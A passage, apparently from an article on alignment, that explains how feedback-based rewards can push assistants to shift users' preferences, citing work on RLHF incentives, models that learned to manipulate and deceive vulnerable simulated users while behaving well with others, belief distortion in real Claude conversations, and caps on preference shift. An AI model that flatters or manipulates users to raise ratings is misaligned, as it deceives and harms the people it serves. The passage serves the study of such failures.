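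| Those at the end | 10 | 20 |

If the writer scores the conversation at the end, maximizing the score means flattering them from the first turn. Carroll and colleagues call such an objective "carte blanche" for influence and argue that standard RLHF resembles it, because people judge replies after reading them. A paid rater who reads the transcript later may not have changed in the same way as the user, but persuasive text can influence the rater too.

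When the user's preferences at each turn determine that turn's reward, influencing them lowers reward at first and raises it later. In the example, influence increases total reward only in conversations of more than two turns. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version for problems with two possible preferences, predictable transitions and an irreversible preference change. If the long-run average reward per turn is higher after the change, every optimal policy causes the change once the horizon is long enough. Short horizons aren't always safe, though. Clickbait can raise reward immediately and lose trust later, so a longer horizon may discourage it.

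Judging the assistant by the user's initial preferences would prevent flattery here, but it could also hold users to views they would have outgrown. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find that each either permits undesirable influence or is too cautious. Under one objective, a policy is acceptable only if every possible version of the user considers it at least as good as the assistant doing nothing, and sometimes doing nothing is the only policy that qualifies.

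Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models on ratings from simulated users. Even when only 2% of these users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving appropriately with everyone else. Inferring a user's hidden type from the transcript helps a model learn what the user needs, but here it also made the misbehavior harder to detect.

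Data from real users provide weaker evidence for the same conclusion. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain et al., 2026) analyzed 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that the assistant might distort users' beliefs, value judgments or actions. Severe potential to distort beliefs was the most common severe kind, and it appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. In separate data from users who gave feedback, conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion received more thumbs-up ratings than average. This doesn't show that the assistant changed anyone's preferences, since users who want to defer to an assistant may also rate it more highly. But most of the users who had acted on false beliefs that the assistant endorsed still held those beliefs, so a rating at the end of the conversation would probably have missed the harm.

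*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limiting how far an assistant may shift a person's preferences, both at each step and over the whole interaction. The second limit matters because small shifts accumulate. If shifts are measured by Wasserstein distance, a cap of 0.01 per turn still allows a total shift of 1 over 100 turns. Enforcing either limit would require estimates of the user's preferences before and after each reply, and of how they would have changed without the assistant.
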